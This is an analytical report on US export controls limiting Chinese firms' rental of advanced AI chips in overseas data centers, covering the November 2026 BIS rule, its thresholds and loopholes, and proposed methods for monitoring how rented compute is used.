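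For training, the evidence mostly supports them. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have relied on rented chips for their most advanced models, and Moonshot reportedly expects to release models much more slowly without overseas computing power.

The amount of computing power rented is also large, although estimates differ. IAPS calculates that renting could increase China's supply of advanced computing power by at least 60% in 2026, based on reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents. That implies about 1.1 million from all other sources. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting adds 1 million to the 3.6 million from other sources, an increase of 28%. The two groups disagree much more about how many chips China already has than about how many it rents.

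The supporters' military argument has less evidence. Huizenga warned that China uses such loopholes for military modernization, but the best documented contracts are with commercial companies, and INF Tech denies doing any military research. The case for a broad restriction therefore depends mainly on competition in AI and on how the models might be used later.

### The case against

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urges Congress to leave such measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Egan and Heim, and Nvidia in its defense of foreign clouds, make more specific arguments for allowing rentals.

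One argument for allowing rentals is that a government can monitor rented chips but not chips in Shenzhen. So far this has been true mostly in theory, because no general rule required operators abroad to report large training runs to Washington. The bill could strengthen the argument by letting BIS license a rental on condition that the operator report what it saw, which gives people who favor supervised renting a reason to support the bill.

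The power to cut tenants off is more real, but its value depends on what they use the chips for. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips would lose its service at once, while one that had finished training a model would keep the model and only be delayed in making the next one. The threat of a cut-off might still influence a tenant's behavior, and Washington would give up that influence if it banned the rental from the start.

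US firms get only part of what Chinese tenants pay. Datasection's Sydney customer agreed to pay $965 million, including the one-off fee, and the chips cost $521 million, so at most 54% of the money could have reached Nvidia. Oracle, an American operator, would keep more of its $7 billion deal with Tencent. Either company would lose much less if other customers took the capacity, and the modest fall in B300 rental prices suggests they are doing so. A longer slump in demand for AI chips would increase the loss.

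Cloud companies would also have to change how they do business. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, warns that the bill could disrupt compliance systems built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that cloud computing is not an export. This argument is stronger against the House version than the Senate's, because the House version could cover any foreign customer and any kind of online service.

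A ban could also push China toward its own chips, as Egan and Heim feared. Developers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for them and have less reason to help Huawei improve its software. In 2026 this was a weak reason to allow rentals, because Huawei made so few chips that it could presumably sell them all whether or not Moonshot could rent in Thailand. If Huawei's production catches up, Chinese developers will be able to use its chips instead, and a restriction will cost American firms more and slow Chinese developers less.

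## The November 2026 US rule on data centers serving Chinese firms

While Congress was debating the Remote Access Security Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to restrict rentals. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that supplies advanced AI chips to a data center now needs a licence if it knows the data center will provide Chinese firms with more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese firm will use them.

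BIS issued the 132-page rule without first seeking public comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). As an "interim final" rule, it is already in force, but BIS may revise it after reading comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have drafted the rule it now has to enforce. Its press release attributed both the text and the order to issue it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had earlier reported, citing two people, that the Commerce Department was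 finishing the rule.

### How a rule about shipments reaches tenants

Under Section 744.24, a supplier still needs a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer of chips, but whether it needs one now depends on who will use the chips afterwards. The rule does not turn a rental into an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it that way. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

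Suppose a server builder sends five racks of GB200 chips to a Japanese company in Osaka. Section 744.24 does not apply if a Japanese bank is going to rent them. With the same racks, route and buyer, the builder needs a licence if it knows that the company has promised all five racks to a firm in Shanghai.

The rule covers shipments to data centers anywhere that serve companies from countries under US arms embargoes. CyberScoop reports, incorrectly, that the rule restricts shipments to data centers in those countries. The rule applies if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group includes China, Russia and Iran, but the large known tenants are Chinese.

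The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" such a company, so using an intermediary does not change whether a licence is needed. If Tencent is the customer behind Datasection's contracts, the chips in Sydney provide computing power "for" Tencent, even though the contract is with a reseller in Tokyo.

BIS will review applications case by case. For Blackwell chips, this is more lenient than the standard for purchases, where BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies. For the H200, the two standards are now similar, because in January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on sales to users in China. How lenient the review is in practice will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

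### What a supplier has to know

The requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese customers at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that such customers exist. A server builder that supplies an ordinary cloud company and sees no sign of Chinese tenants does not need a licence, and it does not break the rule if a Chinese tenant signs up a year later.

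Aivres would clearly have had knowledge in the Jakarta deal, because it introduced INF Tech to Indosat. Knowledge is harder to establish for Datasection's suppliers, because Datasection's filings describe a single large customer without naming it. But two newspapers identified the customer as Tencent in December 2025, so a supplier that shipped more chips for that customer today could hardly claim to be unaware of the possibility.

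BIS also expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers carefully and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even indirectly. If a know-your-customer check shows that a tenant is Chinese, that finding can now trigger a licence requirement.

The rule also takes away a common exemption for foreign-made products, which normally fall outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of their value, usually no more than 25%. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use this exemption if there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain. In that case, a US-origin chip stays under the rule even after a Taiwanese company builds it into a server. The change probably makes little difference to ordinary AI servers, since the chips account for most of their price.

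### The threshold in chips

A supplier needs a licence if the data center will provide the Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the bit length. If the result differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's data sheets need some care, because their headline figures often assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts performance without it, which is usually half as high. Without sparsity, a GB200 chip performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

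5,000 × 8 = 40,000.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 40,000 gives 300 chips.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Most full units without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | about 15,830 | 758 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | 5,000 (8-bit) | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
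| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 222 | 27 eight-chip servers |
| GB300 | 15,000 (4-bit) | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks of 72 |

A Chinese tenant can therefore rent up to four GB200 racks without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. INF Tech's 2,304 chips have a TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. At the price Indosat paid, about $43,000 a chip, enough hardware to reach the threshold would cost roughly $13 million.

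One B200 counts as much as 2.3 H100s, which roughly reflects how much faster it is. The comparison between the GB200 and the GB300 is less fair. The GB300 has a higher TPP because of its 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. The two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit numbers, but a tenant can rent only two thirds as many GB300s as GB200s.

BIS says it wants to keep Chinese firms from reaching a level of computing power that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The threshold seems low enough to achieve this for training. At 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, a cluster at the threshold would need just over two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023, compared with about 100 days for INF Tech's cluster. A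 tenant below the threshold could still train small models, adapt existing ones and use models to answer users' questions.

TPP measures how fast a cluster is, not how much work it does. A tenant that rents 300 GB200s for a year stays within the limit, while one that rents 3,000 for a month exceeds it tenfold, even though it gets a sixth less computing in total. A limit on total operations, like the one Egan and Heim proposed for identity checks, would be looser for the second tenant.

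### Linked data centers

Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid it simply by dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

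INF Tech could split its 2,304 chips among eight unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at each. But it could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly, and those connections could make the sites count as linked. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. Even then, software that sends each question to the least busy site would be balancing workloads, which could also make the sites count as linked.

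The tenant might also connect the sites itself. Suppose a Shanghai company rents 250 GB200s from each of four unrelated operators and joins them with its own software. Each operator supplies less than the threshold and may know nothing of the other three. Even if BIS decided that the four sites were linked, it would have trouble showing that any operator knew.

A related question is whether the threshold applies to each Chinese tenant in a building separately or to all of them together. If ten tenants rent 100 GB200s each, the total is 40 million TPP, but no tenant comes close to the threshold alone. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Since the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP, a cautious operator would add the ten together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up TPP among the main issues companies should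 consider commenting on.

### New tenants and existing ones

If chips already in a data center are later rented to Chinese tenants above the threshold, the operator needs a licence, not the supplier. A change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, so an Indonesian operator makes a transfer when it replaces a tenant bank in Jakarta with a company in Shanghai, even if the server itself is unchanged. The requirement applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

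Data centers that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose that penalty because an operator that keeps serving the same tenant neither ships chips nor changes their use, so it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that broke the EAR.

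Losing access to future chips would badly hurt an operator that wants to grow. Indosat, for example, is backing a venture that plans to open 200 megawatts of capacity in 2027. An operator with one finished cluster and a tenant committed for three years has less to lose, at least until its chips become outdated.

The wording also leaves little time, because operators must "obtain" a licence by the deadline. An application still pending with BIS on 17 February would apparently not be enough. Operators could avoid needing a licence by renting fewer chips to Chinese firms. Indosat, for example, could keep INF Tech as a customer if it cut the cluster from 2,304 chips to 300.

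### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, is likely to be one of the main beneficiaries.

If a company rents 1,000 GB200s to run its video feed and 250 for a language model, only the 250 appear to count, which is below the threshold. But the company can switch the other 1,000 to a language model by starting a different program, so an operator that relies on the exception needs a way to know what the chips are running. A rental contract that names the purpose would help, though the operator would mostly be trusting the tenant to keep to it.

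### Licences for five countries

BIS also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", so the requirement mainly targets smuggling. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

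The requirement also helps BIS address remote access, because BIS can ask licence applicants who their tenants will be. If the requirement had been in force in 2024, Aivres would have needed a licence to ship the racks to Indosat, and BIS could have asked about the tenant.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan writes must be done monthly. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if they are for its other customers, but needs one if they are for a large Chinese customer. The table shows how both requirements would apply if the operators ordered the reported chips today. It assumes GB200s for Aolani and H100s for Oracle, whose chip models are uncertain.

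| Tenant and operator | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Country licence as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech at Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 GB200 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Tencent (reported) at Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 B300 | 45 | No |
| Tencent (reported) at Datasection, Inzai | 5,080 B300 | 23 | No |
| Tencent at Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | 30 | Yes |
| ByteDance at Aolani, Malaysia | about 36,000 | 120 | Yes |
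| Tencent at Oracle, Southeast Asia | about 100,000 | 130 or more | No, Oracle is American |

All six are far above the threshold, so BIS could have set it several times higher and still covered them all. The low threshold matters more for smaller developers and for companies that try to split their rentals.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in the five countries. Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia for a local bank by reporting the shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve the same chips for the same customer. Zankore, the Indosat-backed venture that is 49% owned by Qatar's Ooredoo, would also have to wait.

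BIS threatens governments as well as companies. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. This puts pressure on countries such as Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its government might rather ask operators about their tenants than risk restrictions on its other trade with the United States.

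### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 that it would not enforce its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text remained in the regulations until November 2026. The new rule removes most of it, including the control on unpublished model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips can therefore take the weights home without a licence, so BIS can do more by preventing the training than by acting after the model is finished.

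According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept its worldwide claim over foreign-made products of US technology. Section 744.24 can therefore apply when a Taiwanese manufacturer sells Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips to an Australian operator, even though no American company takes part in the sale.

The new system is narrower than the Diffusion Rule in most of the world because it has no general caps on how many chips a country may buy. But it is stricter on Chinese tenants in Japan and Australia, since the Diffusion Rule would have placed few restrictions on Datasection's reported rentals to Tencent.

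### Were some earlier deals already unlawful?

BIS presents section 744.24 as partly a new restriction and partly a continuation of existing ones. It says that exporting advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a licence. If "for" covers chips that an operator buys to rent to a particular Chinese customer, some earlier exports broke the law. Morrison Foerster warns that this reading is open to challenge.

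BIS's best argument is that the 2009 opinion did not deal with shipments, so an exporter that knew one Chinese company would use every chip could not rely on the opinion. This argument is stronger for INF Tech and for Datasection's customer, which were lined up as customers before the operators bought the chips, than for a general cloud with some Chinese users.

The rule contains evidence against this argument. BIS called the control on data centers an extension of existing ones. It also gave operators 90 days to get licences, which would be odd if they were already breaking the law. A company facing a penalty could add that BIS had twice published its view of cloud computing and had never publicly said that the view was different for large tenants.

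Most of the known rentals were therefore probably lawful, though a court could decide otherwise about an exporter that itself arranged the rental. No penalty for such a deal has become public.

To get a licence by February and keep a Chinese tenant, an operator has to tell BIS who the tenant is and how much computing power it uses. If BIS thinks the original shipment was unlawful, the application could provide evidence against the exporter, and perhaps against the operator. Because of this uncertainty, some operators may prefer to end the rental quietly.

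### What the rule does not reach

Section 744.24 does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may even build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such remote access.

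The rule formally covers operators outside the United States, because the chips remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. But BIS has less power over an operator with no American offices, bank accounts or staff. It can put the operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, but that mainly prevents future purchases, and the operator can keep using the chips it already has.

Hidden customers are a greater weakness. If a reseller in Singapore conceals that its client is in Shanghai, the operator may unknowingly exceed the threshold without breaking the rule, because BIS would have to prove that the operator knew or ignored strong signs. Although the rule gives honest operators a reason to investigate such resellers, it also encourages dishonest operators to use them.

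BIS can find these arrangements more easily in the five listed countries than elsewhere, because most exporters have to apply for a license before they ship. In Japan, Australia or Britain, a supplier that believes no Chinese firm will use the chips does not apply. BIS gets no application from a supplier that has checked carefully, one that was deceived or one that is lying, so it would have to depend on journalists, informants or company filings like Datasection's to tell them apart.

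Its enforcement staff would then have to follow up each lead, often in a country where they can inspect a data center only with permission. The Megaspeed investigation has led to no public charges since 2024, even though it involves missing chips, which are easier to look for than a concealed customer. The same staff now also have to deal with tenants in data centers worldwide.

Much of the rule's effect will therefore depend on companies obeying it without being inspected. Large chipmakers, server builders and banks have a lot to lose from breaking it, and cloud companies would struggle to expand without them.

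### The first weeks

Chinese companies began to prepare before the rule came out. On 12 November, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure Nvidia capacity overseas. Other companies had contacted data center operators, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The report relied on three unnamed people, who said the companies were worried that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive could lead to tighter restrictions.

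The rush probably gained them little. A rental above the threshold that began before the rule came out can continue without a licence only until 17 February. If a company had reserved chips that had not yet shipped, the supplier now needs a licence to send them. The main exception is for chips already on their way on 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI reports that those shipments may be completed by 21 December, though Morrison Foerster notes that conditions apply.

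The supply of new chips to the region fell quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

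SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues. The figure is plausible because the reported Chinese contracts of Oracle, Nscale and Datasection alone total about $11.4 billion, though nobody has reported that those contracts are the ones affected. But the figure combines delays with cancellations, and a delayed project may go ahead in a few months if BIS grants a licence.

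In the same article, SemiAnalysis separately estimates from trade statistics that suspicious shipments in 2026 totaled at least $11 billion. That figure mostly covers chips that seem to have entered China and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

Some sellers of Nvidia's chips reportedly already go further than the rule requires, refusing to supply any operator that would rent new capacity to Chinese firms, even though a supplier may lawfully equip an operator that rents 300 GB200s to a Chinese company. Their caution makes commercial sense because checking that a tenant stays below 12 million TPP takes continuing effort, and losing a small tenant costs little. The sellers' policies may therefore affect small Chinese developers more than the threshold does.

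Larger Chinese developers expect delays, and Moonshot and Z.AI have reportedly warned of later releases, according to people familiar with their plans. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and keep running models for users overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule treats running a model no more leniently than training one, but running is easier to divide among small, separate sites. Training in China would have to rely on Chinese-made chips, H200-class chips that BIS has licensed, or smuggled chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, the rule will make smuggled chips more valuable and location checks more useful than they were when Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

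## Monitoring what rented chips are used for

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies may rent, and it exempts recommender systems. A know-your-customer (KYC) check can identify a tenant, but it doesn't show whether the company is renting 200 chips or 20,000, or whether it is using them for a video feed or a language model. An operator can learn a good deal about both the amount and the use from records it mostly keeps already, without reading the tenant's code or data.

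Two proposals started this line of work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), Shavit (2023) proposed that governments use logs kept by the chips to check that nobody had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. He thought this might even make some export controls unnecessary, if the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for the restricted chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) would give much of the checking to cloud companies, which already measure how much computing their customers use.

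### What an operator can see

| Record | Who collects it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Every provider, for billing | The most computing the tenant can have done |
| Power draw | Providers, to maintain the servers | Whether the chips are busy, and in what rhythm |
| Traffic between servers | Providers, to maintain the network | Which servers are working on the same job |
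| Traffic in and out of the data center | Providers, sometimes for billing | Whether the tenant is serving outside users or working with chips elsewhere |
| Processor and memory activity | Some providers | How hard the chips are working, and on what type of job |
| Code, data and model settings | Normally nobody but the tenant | What the job is for |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already use such records to understand their customers' workloads and improve their services. Billing records are the most reliable, because a tenant can hardly change how many chips it has rented. Readings from inside the servers may be unavailable if the tenant rents bare machines and installs its own operating system, but the operator can still measure power and network traffic from outside.

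### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues call estimating a customer's total computing "compute accounting". The simplest version needs only billing records and an assumption about utilization, the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed × utilization.

Take the 10,000 B300 chips that Datasection ordered for its customer in Sydney. In a year they would supply 87.6 million chip-hours. Each can perform about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization the total is

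(87.6 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

The best-known regulatory threshold is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size. The Sydney cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 129 days. It would take 103 days at 50% utilization and 171 days at 30%.

The total is an upper limit on the computation used for any single job, because the customer may have trained ten small models instead of one large one, or left half the chips idle. An operator that can read the chips' activity counters can replace the assumed utilization with a measurement, then use the type of job to work out how much of the total went to training.

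Even specialists can get such estimates wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Those figures give 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. An error of that size hardly matters to a regulator looking for the few largest customers, but it would matter a great deal to a customer close to a legal limit.

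The threshold in the November rule does not require such an estimate, because an operator can add up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it rents to Chinese companies without monitoring them. The limit is also much lower in practice, because a cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold, running at 40% utilization, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Monitoring is more useful for deciding whether chips in different buildings count together as "linked data centers". Constant heavy traffic between two sites suggests they are sharing a job. An operator that rents 250 GB200s to a Shanghai company might notice that the chips exchange data all day with another company's data center. This would not prove that the tenant was combining clusters, but it would give the operator a reason to ask about it.

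### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring the type of job from signals such as power draw. It works because training a model puts different demands on the chips than running a finished one (inference).

Each training step makes predictions, calculates how to change the model's weights to improve them, and then updates the weights. Calculating the changes takes about twice as many operations as making the predictions. Inference only makes predictions. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, exchange results and start again, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second. During inference, users' questions arrive at irregular times, so the power draw has no such regular cycle.

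Data center engineers already plan around the difference between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of cloud data centers. That study found that operators could safely promise other machines about 21% of the power reserved for inference, but only about 3% of the power reserved for training, because the chips used for training all reach peak power at the same time.

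The best classifiers cited by Heim and colleagues in 2024 had been trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs and were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, with more standardized software than real customers use. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

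Four papers from 2026 addressed training more directly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor, but with software trained to recognize only the work a customer had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter on a whole facility.

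| Experiment | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, read once a second | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other jobs wrongly flagged as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | All ordinary training flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
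| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings over five-minute periods | At least 96% of training runs detected, with a 1% false-alarm rate |

The results suggest an operator would not need elaborate equipment. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but accuracy barely changed when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. They found the weight update especially easy to recognize because it mostly moves data through memory and draws less power than the rest of the training step.

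The laboratory conditions were much simpler than those in a real data center. Kimpson tested one small model with 168 million parameters, while Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips at a time, whereas a tenant needs more than 41 eight-chip B200 servers to exceed the threshold in the November rule. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on one model of data center chip and tested it on another, its accuracy stayed above 90% but was often below the overall figure.

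The facility meter would be the cheapest to install, but the evidence for it is the weakest because nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues generated their readings with a mathematical model that other researchers published in 2025 to study AI's effect on power grids. They borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to detect the regular cycle of a training run even as its frequency drifts. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. It detects any regular cycle, so other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

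In the simulation, the main job also used 90% of the power used for AI work. INF Tech's racks would make up only about a seventh of the chip capacity Indosat expected to have by the third quarter of 2026. A meter on a shared building's main power supply might miss a tenant of that size, so the operator would probably need a meter on the tenant's own supply.

### What the error rates mean in practice

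A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose 10 of an operator's 1,000 jobs are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four flags would be mistaken.

Looking only at the largest customers avoids much of this problem. Heim and colleagues recommend starting with the few hardware configurations big enough to train a leading model. Customers who rent them would declare what they use them for, and the provider would check these declarations with automated classification. It would investigate unclear cases before reporting anyone.

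Continuous monitoring could also produce many false alarms. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, an operator that watched 10,000 chips separately would get about 1,100 an hour. Combining the readings should help, because chips in a large training run follow the same rhythm and random errors on separate chips do not. Tests on large clusters are needed to find out how much it would help.

These figures are for undisguised work. Accuracy can be considerably lower when someone disguises the work, so a result of "no training found" is weaker evidence about a tenant determined to hide training than about a cooperative one.

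### Recognizing a recommender system

Applying the exception for recommender systems is harder than detecting training. The November rule limits both training and running AI models, so an operator has to distinguish a video feed from a chatbot, even though both use inference. Recommenders also need training, which a simple training detector might flag. The 2026 experiments concentrated on language models and other common workloads, so they provide little evidence on how well a classifier could identify recommenders.

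Running a recommender and training a language model can differ in their physical readings. Many recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables of information about users and products, which keeps memory busy relative to the processors. Training a language model keeps the processors busy and exchanges little data with the outside world. But some newer recommenders use the same kind of neural network as language models, so the two may produce more similar readings.

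Kimpson's method seems better suited to the exception because it needs no examples of forbidden work. If ByteDance declared that 1,000 chips were running its video feed, the operator could record the current they normally draw and watch for anything different. The recordings would have to cover everything the chips normally do. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. ByteDance would probably also need to allow new recordings whenever it redesigned its feed.

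Detecting a change of use would matter legally because the operator could need a licence once its tenant started running a different program on the same servers.

A tenant could also prove what its chips are being used for. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area that can verify the software running in it. Heim and colleagues suggest that a tenant could use this "confidential computing" to prove one fact about a job while keeping the code and data secret. In principle, ByteDance could show that its chips were running a recommender the operator had approved, but in 2024 the techniques still needed testing in commercial use.

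### Signed usage reports

An operator's records are of little use to a regulator if the operator is dishonest, as Megaspeed's accusers say it is. Shavit's answer is to have the chips keep records that the operator cannot quietly rewrite:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the AI model that is in its memory.
2. It turns the copy into a hash, a short fingerprint that would be different if the model were different.
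3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key, as in a location check, and sends it to a server the regulator trusts. Alternatively, it stores the fingerprint for inspectors to collect.
4. The chip's owner keeps a full record of the training run and has to show that it would have produced a model with that fingerprint.

The regulator could then establish how many operations the run took and some facts about the data, while encryption-based methods would keep the model secret. A simpler signed report might contain only the chip's identity, its hours of use and a count of operations, which would be enough to check a limit on the amount of computation.

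Inspectors would still have to examine some chips for tampering, but not many. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 3,800 of them for 30 days to train a model with just under 10²⁵ operations. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.6% chance of having taken part and kept a useful log. After *n* inspections, the chance of having found at least one such chip is

1 − (1 − 0.036)ⁿ,

which reaches 90% when *n* is 63. The company would therefore face about 770 inspections a year. Smaller training runs use fewer chips and would take more inspections to find.

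Several organizations would have to cooperate. The chipmaker would write the logging software and make sure chips ran only approved versions. A regulator or an international body would run the server and employ the inspectors. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor runs of 10²⁵ operations across 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

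Shavit's scheme had two important gaps in 2023. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and there was no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. The classifiers of 2026 have partly closed the second gap. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects power and temperature, two of the nine readings Rahman and Tajdari used.

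The nine readings are trustworthy only if nobody can falsify them on the way to the regulator. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore prefer a sensor that the inspector owns. This would require physical access to the servers and probably continuous on-site supervision, which is a lot to ask of an operator in another country.

### Operating licences that expire

Usage reports reveal a breach to a regulator but do not stop it. O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that work only with a renewable operating licence. The licence is a digital key that unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key.

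A month's licence for one GB200 rack at 40% utilization would cover about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly 60% of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. INF Tech's 32 racks would use about 6 × 10²⁴ a month. If BIS controlled the keys, it could refuse to renew the licence of any operator that kept an unlicensed Chinese tenant, even if the operator had no business in the United States.

Proposals differ over who should issue the keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the job to a national regulator or a treaty body, which would set a quota for each operator. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the company that provides the computing power authorizes the chips. Authorization by the provider would help against theft but would do little about remote access if the provider were hiding the tenant.

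Every buyer would have reason to worry about depending on such a system. A dispute with Washington, a fault in the licence server or an attack on it could shut down a data center in Jakarta. A chip that needs regular permission to run would also make Chinese suspicions of backdoors more credible.

Expiring licences are also much further from use than reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates reporting to regulators as possible with current technology but finds that chip-enforced licences still need research and development. These licences would have to be built into new chips, so they might not affect the servers that Chinese companies already rent.

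### Why operators would still need identity checks

None of these methods identifies the company that benefits from the work. If a bank in Jakarta and a company in Shanghai trained the same model on the same servers, the chips would use the same power for the same number of hours. A signed report would contain the same count of operations, and an expiring licence would run out on the same day.

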